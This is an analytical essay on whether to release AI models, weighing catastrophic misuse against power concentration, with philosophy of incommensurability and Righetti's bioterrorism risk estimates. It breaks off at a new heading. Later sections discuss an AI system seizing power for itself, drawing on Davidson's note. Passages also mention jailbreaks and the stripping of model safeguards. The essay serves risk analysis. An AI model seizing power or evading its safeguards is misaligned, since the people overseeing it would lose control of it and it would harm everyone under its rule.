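# Comparing Misuse Risk and Power Concentration When Deciding Whether to Release an AI Model

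## The release decision and the two dangers

A release decision determines who may use an AI model and on what terms. The company that trained the model usually makes this decision, but a government can order it to withhold or withdraw the model. The decision involves two dangers, and reducing one can make the other worse. If many people can use a very capable model, a few of them may use it to cause mass death or comparable damage. Restricting access to a few people may give them control over everyone else that no election, court or competitor can check.

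### The range of access

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that are set during training and used to turn a user's request into an answer. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model, so deciding whether to release it largely means deciding who gets a copy and who may only send requests to one. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, training data and code anyone can freely download. Most disputes concern four positions in that range.

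The most closed option is internal use only, in which the company uses the model but does not release it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) cites growing evidence that leading companies already use models internally, sometimes long before releasing them, and that they may have strong commercial reasons never to release their best future models. Their staff can use such a model for research on the next one. Outsiders learn little about internal use. When a public product goes wrong, people notice and the company often fixes it, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use produces no such signals. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers to report how they use a model in developing others, but according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), it does not specify which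 facts about internal use they must disclose.

The next most open option is restricted access, where the developer lets only chosen partners use the model. The AI company Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos 5 to selected cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. At the same time, it sold Claude Fable 5, which VPNCentral's *U.S. Export Control Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Claude Fable 5* describes as a public model of the same class with stronger safeguards.

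Fable 5 is an example of the third position, a public service with safeguards. The weights stay on servers that the developer controls, and customers send requests over the internet. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that this lets the developer check who users are, limit how much they ask for and block them at any time. The safeguards can still be bypassed by jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to do what its safeguards forbid. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it suspected no provider can yet make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. It aimed instead to make them narrow or expensive, and it kept customers' data for 30 days to study the ones that worked.

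The most open form of release is publishing the model's weights. Anyone can then download, run and modify the model without further involvement from the developer.

### What a developer can take back

Access to a hosted model is reversible, and an episode in June 2026 showed how quickly. On 12 June the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for every customer, as Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, recounts. By 1 July they were running again, as Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported. Whatever one thinks of the order, it worked mechanically: a service with hundreds of millions of users went off and came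 back on. (Switching a model off does not undo what people have already done with it, of course. An attack program that someone wrote on 11 June still existed on 13 June.)

Unless the weights are stolen, internal use and restricted access are even easier to stop, since fewer people depend on them. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of stolen weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the most capable attackers. Like published weights, stolen weights can't be recalled, and they would be held by people who had set out to get them.

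A developer cannot recall published weights, because every download is a complete copy that can run without contacting the developer. Websites that host models can delete their own copies, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a real obstacle for casual wrongdoers, but a determined person can find the weights elsewhere or may have saved them already. A company can fix a hosted model for all its users at once, while the publisher of open weights can only offer a new version and hope that people adopt it. Users can also remove the model's built-in safeguards by training it further on harmful examples until it stops refusing.

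Just Security argued in 2026 that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would not recall weights that people have already downloaded. Anderljung and Hazell conclude in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* that developers should sometimes refrain from publishing high-risk systems, since nobody can reverse publication even if severe harm begins to appear.

Publishing a model is irreversible, whereas a developer that holds one back can still publish it later. This is a good reason to wait when better evidence is coming. It would settle far more cases if the effects of waiting could always be reversed, but whether they can depends on the second danger, power concentration.

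### Weak actors and strong actors

Catastrophic misuse means ill-intentioned people using a model to cause mass death or comparable damage. Power concentration means a small group gaining control over decisions that many people and institutions now share. It comes in degrees, and the extreme is single-actor dominance, in which one company, state or person has power that no rival can check.

Lock-in is an arrangement of power or values that becomes very hard to reverse for a very long time. A company that leads the field for eighteen months and then loses its lead has concentrated power without locking anything in. Lock-in also doesn't require a single ruler, since several governments could produce it by dividing the world between them and keeping one another in office. The possibility of lock-in undermines the simple argument for waiting. If a developer withholds a model and somebody uses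 the advantage to make their position permanent, publishing the weights later won't undo it.

The word "misuse" often covers both dangers, and the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris has argued that this causes confusion. In the first threat Shlegeris describes, weak actors gain destructive abilities. The standard example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that made a serious effort to produce biological weapons and failed. A model that supplied the missing skill might have changed the outcome. This threat is grave only where the ability favours attack, because otherwise the same model would help defenders as much. In the second threat, actors who are already strong gain abilities that nobody can challenge. A head of government might use AI to overturn the constitution and then monitor the whole population, or the chief executive of an AI company might use its models to seize power. Shlegeris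 objects that people justify work on misuse by pointing to terrorists and then speak as if the work had dealt with misuse in general.

Safeguards against misuse do little to prevent power concentration, because they restrict customers and not the people who control the model. A developer trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, filters inputs and outputs, and closes the accounts of customers who keep making such requests. The developer's leadership can bypass these safeguards because it has the weights and often a version of the model that refuses nothing. A government that takes over the company gains the same access. Computer security doesn't help much either, since it keeps out intruders and these people have authorized access.

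One reply to Shlegeris is that refusals still offer some protection. If the ordinary model reliably refuses to help with a coup, a chief executive who wants its help must ask for the unrestricted version, and a company can make rules about who gets that. This seems right, but the protection depends on rules that the chief executive cannot quietly rewrite. It also does little to stop officials from extending their power in less dramatic ways, such as watching dissidents more closely. Measures that let more people know what insiders are doing look more promising, because a small conspiracy depends on secrecy.

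Private developers' release decisions cannot affect some kinds of power concentration. In Anthropic's July 2026 position statement on open-weights models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described two fears that match Shlegeris's pair fairly closely. The first was that authoritarian governments would build the strongest models and use them for permanent military superiority or deep repression. The second was attacks by people misusing powerful models, together with models that have serious alignment problems. Amodei, whose company sells closed models, added that the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

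### What a release adds

A release decision should depend on the danger the release adds, since no developer can remove the danger that exists anyway. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) built a framework around this marginal risk, measured against what existing models and other tools already make possible. If an open model gives accurate facts about a dangerous pathogen, but the same facts are on Wikipedia, the model adds almost no risk, and a test that only records its correct answers will overstate the danger of releasing it.

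Under the framework, an analyst must identify the threat and the attacker, estimate the existing risk and defences, and only then look for evidence of an increase in risk. The analyst must also consider how defences would adapt, and state any assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, though they noted that an incomplete analysis may still have reached the right conclusion.

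The right comparison is with what would happen if the developer did not release the model while others kept releasing better ones. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months at cyberattacks and related tasks. If a company published the weights of the best closed model today and that lag held, attackers would get a model of that ability four to seven months early. The marginal cyber risk is then roughly the extra damage they do in that time, plus any added risk from speeding up later models. The damage may still be large, because defenders could have spent those months repairing their software. The estimate also doesn't cover biology, where the lag and the balance between attack and defence may both differ.

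The lag before other developers catch up depends partly on the release decision. Developers can train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and Anthropic holds that this can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. A company that offers a public service gives competitors access to those answers and so helps them catch up quickly, which makes its next release look harmless. If it kept the model in-house, the lag would probably be longer.

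Developers also have a stake in which baseline is used. In June 2026 Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the level of ability shown in the reported jailbreak. That may well be true, but every developer can point to the others, and small increases can add up over many releases.

Withholding a model likewise matters only for the concentration of power it adds, which depends on what rivals have. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, approached US frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). A company that keeps a model to itself gains less power over others when they can download something nearly as good.

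### Where the dangers part and where they move together

Suppose a model can do excellent legal, medical and engineering work but can also guide a novice through making a pathogen. While one company hosts it, that company decides what counts as acceptable use, what to charge and whom to cut off. If the company publishes the weights, it loses this control, and a hospital, a small country or a competitor can run its own copy on its own terms. So can a group that wants to start an epidemic, using a copy with the refusals removed. Release therefore raises misuse risk while reducing power concentration. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe this tension in *Misalignment or misuse?*, observing that open weights give more actors a chance to misuse a model, while keeping powerful AI in few hands risks massive concentration of power. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to increase competition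 among the firms that build on them, but doubt that they will loosen the hold of the few companies that supply chips and computing.

Wider access can also raise both risks at once. Suppose a model is very good at breaking into phones and sorting through their contents. Once the weights are public, a criminal gang uses them for extortion. A repressive government that could never have trained such a model also downloads it, and runs it in a national data centre against the entire opposition. The opposition can download the model too, but lacks the hardware to use it on that scale. Solaiman and colleagues estimated that in early 2025, running the full version of the open-weight model DeepSeek v3 took eight specialised chips costing about $256,000, not including servers. When a model becomes more useful the more copies its owner can run, releasing it to everyone can increase the advantage of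 groups that are already powerful.

Other measures lower both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "uniform improvements" for steps that reduce one risk without raising another. They discuss a different pair of risks, AI systems that seize power for themselves and people who misuse obedient ones, but the idea applies here too. One of their examples is a mandatory risk assessment by outsiders with full access to the model. If the law required one before internal use as well as before release, with regular checks afterwards, examiners who found that the model could design a pathogen could block its release. The same examiners would be well placed to notice executives running an unrestricted copy for their own purposes.

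Even a safety check gives power to whoever can use it to block a release. Anthropic said that the letter of 12 June gave no specific details of the government's concern, and it asked for a transparent and fair statutory process grounded in technical facts. Without such a process, a safety check could become a means of control.

Steps that reduce both dangers ought to come first, since they don't require weighing deaths against freedom. But even after testing and oversight, a developer or government may still face a model whose release would make a mass-casualty attack somewhat more likely and dominance by a single actor somewhat less likely. They then need a way to compare the two dangers.

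## Can deaths and lost freedom be measured in one unit?

Comparing the two dangers seems to require deciding how much of one harm is as bad as a given amount of the other. For example, how many deaths would be as bad as fifty years of worldwide dictatorship? Many people's first reaction is that this question has no answer. They can mean three different things by that, and which one they mean matters for a release decision.

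### No unit, no ranking, or too few facts

The mildest claim is that deaths and lost freedom share no unit. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013) calls values incommensurable when no cardinal scale can measure them both. A cardinal scale shows how far apart two things are, as a thermometer does for temperature. Some cardinal scales also give ratios. A two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick, but 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F. An exchange rate between deaths and lost freedom needs ratios, because it amounts to a claim such as "this dictatorship is five times as bad as that pandemic". But people can rank things without a unit. Most parents would say losing a child is worse than losing a holiday, and would find it bizarre to work out how many times worse.

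A much stronger claim is that nobody could rank the two harms overall, even with full knowledge of both. Chang calls this incomparability and adds that things are always comparable or incomparable in some particular respect. Anyone can rank a pandemic and a dictatorship by how many people they kill or how many elections they cancel. It is harder to say which is worse overall, and two people who include different things in "overall" may be answering different questions.

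The two harms may instead be hard to compare only because we lack information. In that case, one of them is worse, and someone who knew how the dictator would behave and how the pandemic's survivors would fare could say which.

(Writers don't use these words consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, which is a stronger condition than Chang's.)

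If we can't compare deaths with lost freedom because we know too little, research can help. If we can rank the two harms but they have no shared unit, research won't supply one, but a rule that only requires identifying the worst outcome can still work. If nobody could rank them even in principle, that rule fails too, at least for this pair.

### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument that better, worse and equal can all fail to apply starts from a small improvement. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, illustrates it with a choice between careers in law and philosophy, where an extra $1,000 for the lawyer settles nothing. Adapted to the two dangers, it goes like this:

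1. Take a pandemic that kills ten million people and a worldwide dictatorship of some particular length and harshness. Pick the dictatorship so that, after careful thought, neither seems worse than the other.
2. Now suppose the pandemic kills a thousand fewer people. The milder pandemic is plainly better than the original one.
3. The milder pandemic still doesn't seem better than the dictatorship. Someone who was torn before will still be torn.
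4. If the original pandemic and the dictatorship had been exactly equally bad, any improvement to the pandemic would have made it the better of the two. It didn't, so they were not equally bad.

Neither harm is worse, then, and they aren't equal. Anyone who thinks those are the only possibilities must conclude that the two are incomparable.

Step 1 is the obvious weak point, because one of the harms may be slightly worse even if people can't tell. Chang's best answer is that someone who drinks a cup of coffee and a cup of tea may judge that neither tastes better to them, and that a slightly more fragrant tea wouldn't have tasted better than the coffee either. It is hard to see what fact they could be missing. Chang extends the point to a hiring committee that has studied everything two philosophers have written and concludes that neither has shown more talent. The committee has positive evidence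 that neither is better, rather than no idea who is.

Nobody knows as much about a pandemic and a worldwide dictatorship as the committee knows about its options. No one has lived under a global regime equipped with advanced AI, and much of what would make one tolerable or terrible is unknown. The argument shows that "better, worse or equal" may not cover every case, but it gives much less reason to think that this is such a case, because ignorance alone would produce the same hesitation.

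### On a par, or merely vague

Chang accepts the argument up to step 4 but denies that incomparability follows. Mozart doesn't seem more creative than Michelangelo, or less, or exactly as creative. Chang imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly less gifted than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to the hopeless Talentlessi. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi because he is clearly more creative. A tiny difference in talent surely can't make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with the next sculptor up the line, and so on back to Michelangelo. If that is right, Mozart and Michelangelo stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being "on a par".

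One can build a similar chain with dictatorships of increasing length. Ten million deaths are clearly worse than a dictatorship that lasts an afternoon. Adding one more day to the dictatorship never seems enough to make the two impossible to compare, so ten million deaths should still be comparable with a dictatorship that lasts fifty years.

Chang sees two limits to this kind of reasoning. First, it works only where people can balance the relevant considerations against each other. A rule that ranks one situation above another only if somebody is better off and nobody is worse off doesn't allow such balancing, and under that rule, giving one person a single extra unit of welfare can make it possible to rank a pair that couldn't be ranked before. Someone who thinks that political rights forbid balancing will therefore reject the chain. Second, many small changes of degree can add up to a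 change of kind, as when enough pay rises put a lawyer in a different social class. If each step in the chain makes a dictatorship one day longer, it eventually outlasts everyone who remembers anything else. The chain may hold for a dictatorship of fifty years but not for a permanent one, which removes the chance of recovery.

The philosopher John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, sees no need for a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. He compares "worse than" to "redder than". Pure red is definitely redder than a reddish orange, and a bluish purple definitely isn't. For some colours between pure red and bluish purple, it is unclear whether they are redder than the orange, and studying them further wouldn't help, because "redder" is vague. On this view "worse" is vague in the same way, and there are many acceptable ways to make it precise. Ten million deaths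 are worse than an afternoon's dictatorship on all of them, but the answer varies for a dictatorship of twenty or fifty years.

Broome used to rest much of his case on a formal principle about comparatives, but he now accepts that it has exceptions. A stronger argument concerns successive choices. Suppose that in January a government must accept either a certain pandemic risk or a small risk of dictatorship. It finds neither worse and picks the pandemic risk. In June it can swap that for the dictatorship risk, which has since grown. It again finds neither worse, and it swaps. Each choice looks defensible, yet the government has ended up with the larger dictatorship risk when it could have had the smaller one.

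If the options had no ranking at all, it would be hard to say where the government went wrong. Broome can say that at least one of its choices was a mistake. Under any precise definition of "worse", either the small dictatorship risk was better than the pandemic risk, so January's choice was a mistake, or the pandemic risk was better than the larger dictatorship risk, so June's choice was a mistake.

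Whether Broome or Chang is right makes little difference to a single release decision. Broome denies that a rational choice requires believing one option is better, and Chang's parity also allows a justified choice. The puzzle is more worrying over a series of releases, because a developer that decides each case by intuition can end up with a set of decisions that no consistent weighing of deaths against lost freedom would have produced. Writing down a rough exchange rate between the two, even a somewhat arbitrary one, protects against that.

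### Four candidate units

Such a rate needs a unit. Chang notes that Aristotle denied that money could measure every value but hinted that a stipulated currency might be good enough for practical purposes. Being good enough for practical purposes is a sensible standard for the candidate units here.

The simplest unit is expected deaths, which is the number of people an outcome would kill multiplied by its probability. For a pandemic, this captures most of what people fear, though it leaves out illness among survivors, grief and social disruption. It also gives the last ten million deaths in an extinction the same weight as any other ten million, while many philosophers think the loss of all later generations makes extinction far worse than the deaths alone would.

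A count of deaths includes a dictatorship's massacres, which can be enormous. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of all Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The count also reflects some of the harm from ordinary bad government. *What Democracy Does … And Does Not Do* reports that more than fifty recent statistical analyses support the view that democracies are significantly better than authoritarian regimes at preventing early death, although they have no such advantage in immunisation or child malnutrition. But a count of deaths would show no harm from a regime that watched and silenced everyone while keeping them in good health.

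Researchers can put a monetary value on things a death count misses, such as freedom, by finding out what people would give up for them. Adserà, Arenas and Boix (2023), in *Estimating the value of democracy relative to other institutional and economic outcomes*, asked people in Brazil, France and the United States to choose between imaginary societies whose features varied at random. Because personal income was one of the features, they could use the choices to estimate how much extra income would make up for losing free elections. Big Think reported that for Americans the figure was a salary of $230,000 a year. This method has an advantage over asking directly, because few people will tell an interviewer that they would give up their vote for money.

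*The Value of Income, Safety and Elections across the World* (Adsera, Arenas and Boix, 2026), a follow-up in eight countries, found, however, that people valued income and personal safety at roughly similar rates everywhere, while the value they put on free elections varied substantially. An exchange rate between safety and self-government would therefore depend heavily on which country's citizens set it. The respondents were also judging life on a good salary in one undemocratic society. Under a worldwide dictatorship, people would have nowhere to emigrate to, and nobody can survey those who would live under it in three hundred years.

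Large pandemics are also hard to value in money. Economists routinely convert deaths into money, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt does, but what people pay to avoid a small personal risk is little help in valuing a disaster that wrecks the economy in which they earn and spend.

Another candidate is the probability of existential catastrophe. Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* describes existential risks as risks of irrevocably destroying humanity's long-term potential. Greaves observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the stakes are so large that even a tiny cut in the probability could plausibly be worth a great deal. On this measure, a pandemic counts only if it might cause extinction or a collapse without recovery, so one that kills ten million people and then ends counts for almost nothing.

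If an existential catastrophe means losing at least 90% of the future's potential value, a permanent dictatorship that destroys 91% counts in full, while one that destroys 89% doesn't count at all. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi (2026) argue that this all-or-nothing picture is wrong and that counting only existential risk can lead to harmful decisions. *Against Maxipok*, a summary by Forethought, the research group that published the paper, lists values, institutions and distributions of power among the things that could become locked in during the coming century. One commenter on the summary was unpersuaded, guessing that most lock-ins that lead away from the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the value and so count as existential catastrophes anyway. If that guess is right, counting only existential catastrophes leaves out little, but nobody has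 much evidence either way.

Measuring the share of the future's value lost avoids the all-or-nothing threshold by counting partial losses. Gambles can define this scale. A future is half as good as the best one if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best future and extinction. Forethought's *Better Futures* splits the future's value into two parts. "Surviving" is the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing" is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it.

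Suppose that publishing a model would leave the chance of survival at 90% and flourishing at 40% of the best possible future. Withholding it would raise the chance of survival to 91% but, by concentrating power, lower flourishing to 39%. Multiplying the two figures gives 36% if the model is published and about 35.5% if it is withheld, so withholding does slightly more harm than good. Both figures change by one percentage point, but flourishing falls by 2.5% of its original value while survival rises by only about 1.1%.

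This unit suits a permanent dictatorship better than the others do, but it makes most pandemics look negligible, because ten million deaths are a tiny loss when measured against thousands of years. The percentage also depends on a moral judgment that it doesn't show. Someone who thinks self-government is part of a good future will give a flourishing society under a kindly dictator a much lower percentage than someone who cares only about happiness.

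### Ten million deaths against a dictatorship

A pandemic that killed ten million people would kill roughly one in 800 of those now alive. If each of them would otherwise have lived another forty years, their deaths would amount to 400 million lost years of life. We could compare this with a dictatorship that rules eight billion people if we could express the badness of a year under it as an amount of ordinary life that would be equally bad to lose. For each person, this might be an hour a year under a mild regime and a month a year under a harsh one.

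The table shows how large that yearly loss must be before the dictatorship is as bad as the deaths. It assumes a constant population. On average, people alive now live through 35 years of the 50-year regime and 40 years of the permanent one. The long future runs for 10,000 years, an arbitrary figure that is low for a permanent regime.

| Who counts | Dictatorship of fifty years | Dictatorship that never ends |
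|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now | 12.5 hours a year | 11 hours a year |
| Everyone in the next 10,000 years | 9 hours a year | under 3 minutes a year |

A harsh regime that takes the equivalent of a month a year from everyone is worse than the pandemic in every case. A mild one that takes an hour a year is less bad than the pandemic if it lasts fifty years, whether we count only people alive now or everyone over ten thousand years. The two views disagree if the mild regime never ends. If we count only people alive now, it does less than a tenth of the harm of the pandemic's ten million deaths. If we count everyone over ten thousand years, it does about 23 times as much harm as those deaths. Permanence adds very little on the narrower view because people alive now will be dead before most of the harm happens.

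Measuring by share of the future's value gives a similar result. Over ten thousand years, the pandemic destroys about 0.0005% of all the life that people would have lived. The harsh regime destroys about 0.04% if it ends after fifty years and about 8% if it never does. What follows the two temporary disasters could easily matter more than the disasters themselves. For example, a fifty-year dictatorship would do much more harm overall if it handed over to a successor than if it gave way to free government.

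Adding up hours is contentious. Chang cites John Rawls's doctrine that one person's benefit cannot compensate for another's hardship. Someone who accepts this may deny that small losses to any number of people, even billions, could add up to ten million deaths. They would then rank the pandemic as worse than any mild dictatorship, even a permanent one. The calculation also depends on life being worse under the regime, which some people doubt.

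### How bad would the ruler be?

80,000 Hours describes arguments that a future under concentrated power could still turn out all right, though it doesn't find them particularly compelling. AI might create so much wealth that people without any political power would live better than today's richest, if their rulers allowed it. Rulers also repress people partly to stay in power, so a ruler certain of keeping it would have less reason to torture dissidents or censor the press, though spite and fanaticism would remain as motives. And the people in charge might have taken power reluctantly, to stop a reckless race between developers.

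If this is right, the yearly loss in the table could be negative for people alive now, meaning they would be better off under the dictator than without one. The case is weaker for the long future. 80,000 Hours expects concentrated power to mean fewer ways of life and perhaps less reflection about what is worth wanting, and asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. A rich, contented world might be far worse than the one people would otherwise have built. The good treatment would also last only as long as the ruler chose to provide it, because people whose labour nobody needs can't defend it by going on strike.

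A ruler's character also matters when comparing a human dictator with an AI system that seizes power for itself, which is the concern of much work on AI safety. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note he describes as rough, Tom Davidson leans toward the view that the human dictator would be worse, although many people might assume a human would be better simply for being human.

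Davidson compares the values of the humans and AI systems that would actually seize power, rather than those of the average human or AI. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still does. Developers can watch an AI system throughout its training and reward it for being honest and kind, and Davidson thinks current models are nicer than most humans. But an AI takeover would suggest that training had gone badly wrong. Since people know much less about the range of values AI systems might have than about the human range, the AI that took over might be very bad.

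Davidson thinks this reduces the AI's advantage without removing it. Whether an agent seizes power depends mostly on whether it respects laws and other people's freedom, and only partly on what it ultimately wants. A takeover would therefore be strong evidence that developers had failed to make the AI cooperative, but only moderate evidence that it had bad goals. Humans who seize power are likely to be unusually self-obsessed, and some are sadistic or vengeful, traits that an AI with strange goals would have no reason to have. An AI capable of taking over would also be less likely than a human to cause another disaster by mistake, although a human who followed AI advice might do as well.

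Davidson raises the most serious objection. Future systems will probably get most of their training from automated tasks such as programming, which reward productivity rather than kindness. An AI that took over with such drives might fill the future with activity of almost no value to anyone. That worry seems strong enough to leave the overall comparison open. Davidson is also mainly asking how well the winner would use the future. Someone who counts only people alive today might answer differently if they expected an AI to kill everyone and a dictator to spare most people. Still, the original argument is a good reason not to assume that human dominance would be less bad just because the ruler would be human.

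### Domination as a wrong

All of this treats a dictatorship as a quantity of harm, and some people will say that misses what is bad about it. A slave with a kind master is still a slave, and a population whose ruler provides everything has still lost its standing to decide how it lives. The comfort doesn't make up for that loss. Chang traces a version of this thought to Kant, who distinguished things that have a price from things that have dignity and held that only prices can be measured on a scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related argument from Joseph Raz. People offered money to leave their spouse for a month are typically indignant. Raz thinks that refusing to put companionship and money on one scale is part of having companionship, and one could say the same of citizenship.

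Chang doubts that examples like this show incomparability. Someone who would never sell a friendship might happily spend money to gain one. Incomparability would have to hold in both directions, so the refusal looks more like a judgment that friendship matters far more than money. The indignant citizen may likewise be ranking freedom very high rather than declining to rank it.

The objection also favours one side of the release decision less clearly than it first appears to. An engineered pandemic is mass murder, which wrongs its victims as well as harming them. If wrongs are hard to measure, that difficulty applies to deaths from misuse as well as to freedom lost through concentrated power.

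Giving freedom from domination absolute priority over preventing deaths is coherent and needs no exchange rate between the two. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses the same structure for a different purpose, giving an instruction to shut down priority over every other task an AI might have, however valuable. In release decisions, absolute priority would require a developer to let ten million people die to remove a one-in-a-billion chance of dictatorship, which few people would accept. A more plausible rule is that only domination above a certain severity outranks any number of deaths. But a developer never chooses between certainties, so it would still have to decide what chance of such domination to tolerate.

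The usual reply to people who refuse to set an exchange rate between deaths and lost freedom is that their choices will imply one anyway. Suppose a developer believes that publishing a model's weights would add a 1% chance of an attack that kills ten million people and remove a 0.1% chance of a permanent dictatorship. If it multiplies each harm by its probability and then withholds the weights, it has treated the dictatorship as no worse than 100 million deaths.

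The developer may not have based its decision on a comparison of the two harms. It may have been following the law, a promise, or a rule against helping murderers, none of which involves a number. Or it may have been unable to compare the two risks and picked one anyway. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a person who must choose between options they cannot compare will look irrational to an AI that learns from their choices, because they may choose at random and reverse themselves later. If the developer had faced the same odds a month later and published the model, the same reasoning would have implied that the dictatorship was at least as bad as 100 million deaths, so its choices would not have given a consistent measure of the harm.

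Choosing between the two risks therefore doesn't prove that deaths and lost freedom can be measured in one unit, but the figure of 100 million is still useful because it is the point at which the decision would change, given those probabilities. If every rate that the developer finds defensible is on one side of that figure, the developer doesn't need a precise rate. If defensible rates fall on both sides, the remaining disagreement is about whether the rate is above or below 100 million, which is a much narrower question than how to weigh deaths against freedom. Even people who think no number can capture the wrong of domination can say whether they would accept 100 million deaths to prevent it.

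## What can be estimated about catastrophic misuse

Because no AI-assisted epidemic has occurred, a developer can't use past cases to support a claim that publishing a model would add, say, a 1% chance of a deadly attack. Analysts instead split the risk into steps, use evidence to estimate the probability of each step, and multiply the probabilities.

### The chain

The simplest estimate multiplies four numbers: how many attempts at mass harm occur in a year, what share of the attackers would use the model, how much it would raise their chance of success, and how many people would die if they succeeded. Suppose there is one serious attempt every ten years, half of the attackers would use the model, it would raise their chance of success from 2% to 4%, and a successful attack would kill a million people. Releasing the model would then cause 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 additional deaths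 a year on average.

The 2% already includes whatever help other models and tools give, so the result is the marginal risk. A release might also lead more people to try, or make a successful attack deadlier. In that case, the analyst has to calculate the whole chain with and without the release and take the difference.

Righetti (2025) worked out a longer chain of estimates in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* for one kind of attack, in which a lone person or a very small group builds a virus to start an epidemic. The chain starts with the number of people who have some relevant education and enough money. The next factors are the share of them who could build a virus in a laboratory, the share of those who could also get the materials and avoid the police, and how many would try in a given year. The last two are the chance that a released virus spreads widely and the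 number of deaths if it does.

Righetti compares a baseline with a future in which AI, without added safeguards, coaches people through both the laboratory work and the planning. AI would count as reaching that level if it enabled ten more in every hundred science and engineering graduates to build a virus as complex as influenza, and helped people write attack plans that expert judges found satisfactory.

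| Righetti's estimate (90% range) | Baseline | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| People able to carry out such an attack | 89,000 (23,000–405,000) | 981,000 (206,000–4.9 million) |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% (10–40%) | 20% (10–40%) |
| Chance of such an epidemic each year | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) |
| Deaths if it happens | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) | 2.5 million (0.1–10 million) |
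| Expected deaths each year | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) |

Coaching multiplies the number of able people by eleven but the yearly risk by only seven, because most of the newcomers lack a doctorate in laboratory biology and Righetti thinks such people are much less likely to try. Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) reviewed the work and gave their own figures. Their median estimate of the risk rose from 0.1% to 0.6% a year, and their median estimate of deaths rose from 2,000 to 8,000.

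The central figures for deaths appear to be medians, since 1.05% of 2.5 million is about 26,000, not 14,000. The expected loss is the mean, which is higher because the range extends much further above the median than below it. If the estimates follow a lognormal distribution, a common assumption for quantities calculated by multiplication, a median of 14,000 with that range implies a mean above 50,000. That is closer to Ryan Greenblatt's figure of 100,000 deaths a year.

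Righetti's chain also leaves out states, larger groups such as Aum Shinrikyo, and weapons that don't spread from person to person. A full estimate of biological misuse would need a separate chain for each.

### Attempts and deaths

No terrorist has yet started an epidemic, so Righetti inferred the rate of attempts from similar cases. One database records 581 attempts by terrorists to get a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, of which 263 succeeded. The number of cases relevant to epidemics is less clear. Righetti uses 130 biological attempts in one calculation and 13 people pursuing biological agents in another. A case-by-case reading suggested that in thirty years about two people with science degrees might have switched to an epidemic weapon if they could have built one. That is roughly one attempt a year for every 100 million people with science degrees. Righetti also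 uses known plots to assassinate US presidents as a comparison, and these are about ten times as common among Americans.

Public records also omit plots that police quietly stopped or plotters abandoned. The United States has had about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or one every three years. Some specialists told Righetti that more than ten people a year intend such an attack, which is over thirty times the rate of public incidents.

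The absence of any deliberate epidemic is only weak evidence that the risk is 0.15% a year rather than 1%. At 0.15% a year, the probability of thirty years without one would be about 96%, and at 1% it would still be 74%. If a model raised the risk from the lower figure to the higher, the increase would probably not be detectable in the record for decades.

The evidence on deaths is better, because historians and epidemiologists have studied natural epidemics in detail, but the average depends mostly on how likely the worst epidemics are. Most of the estimates Righetti collected fall between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths per epidemic, but the range drops to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million without epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. Forecasters, especially the subject experts, thought an engineered epidemic of that size was far less likely than the natural record implies.

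### Who would use the model

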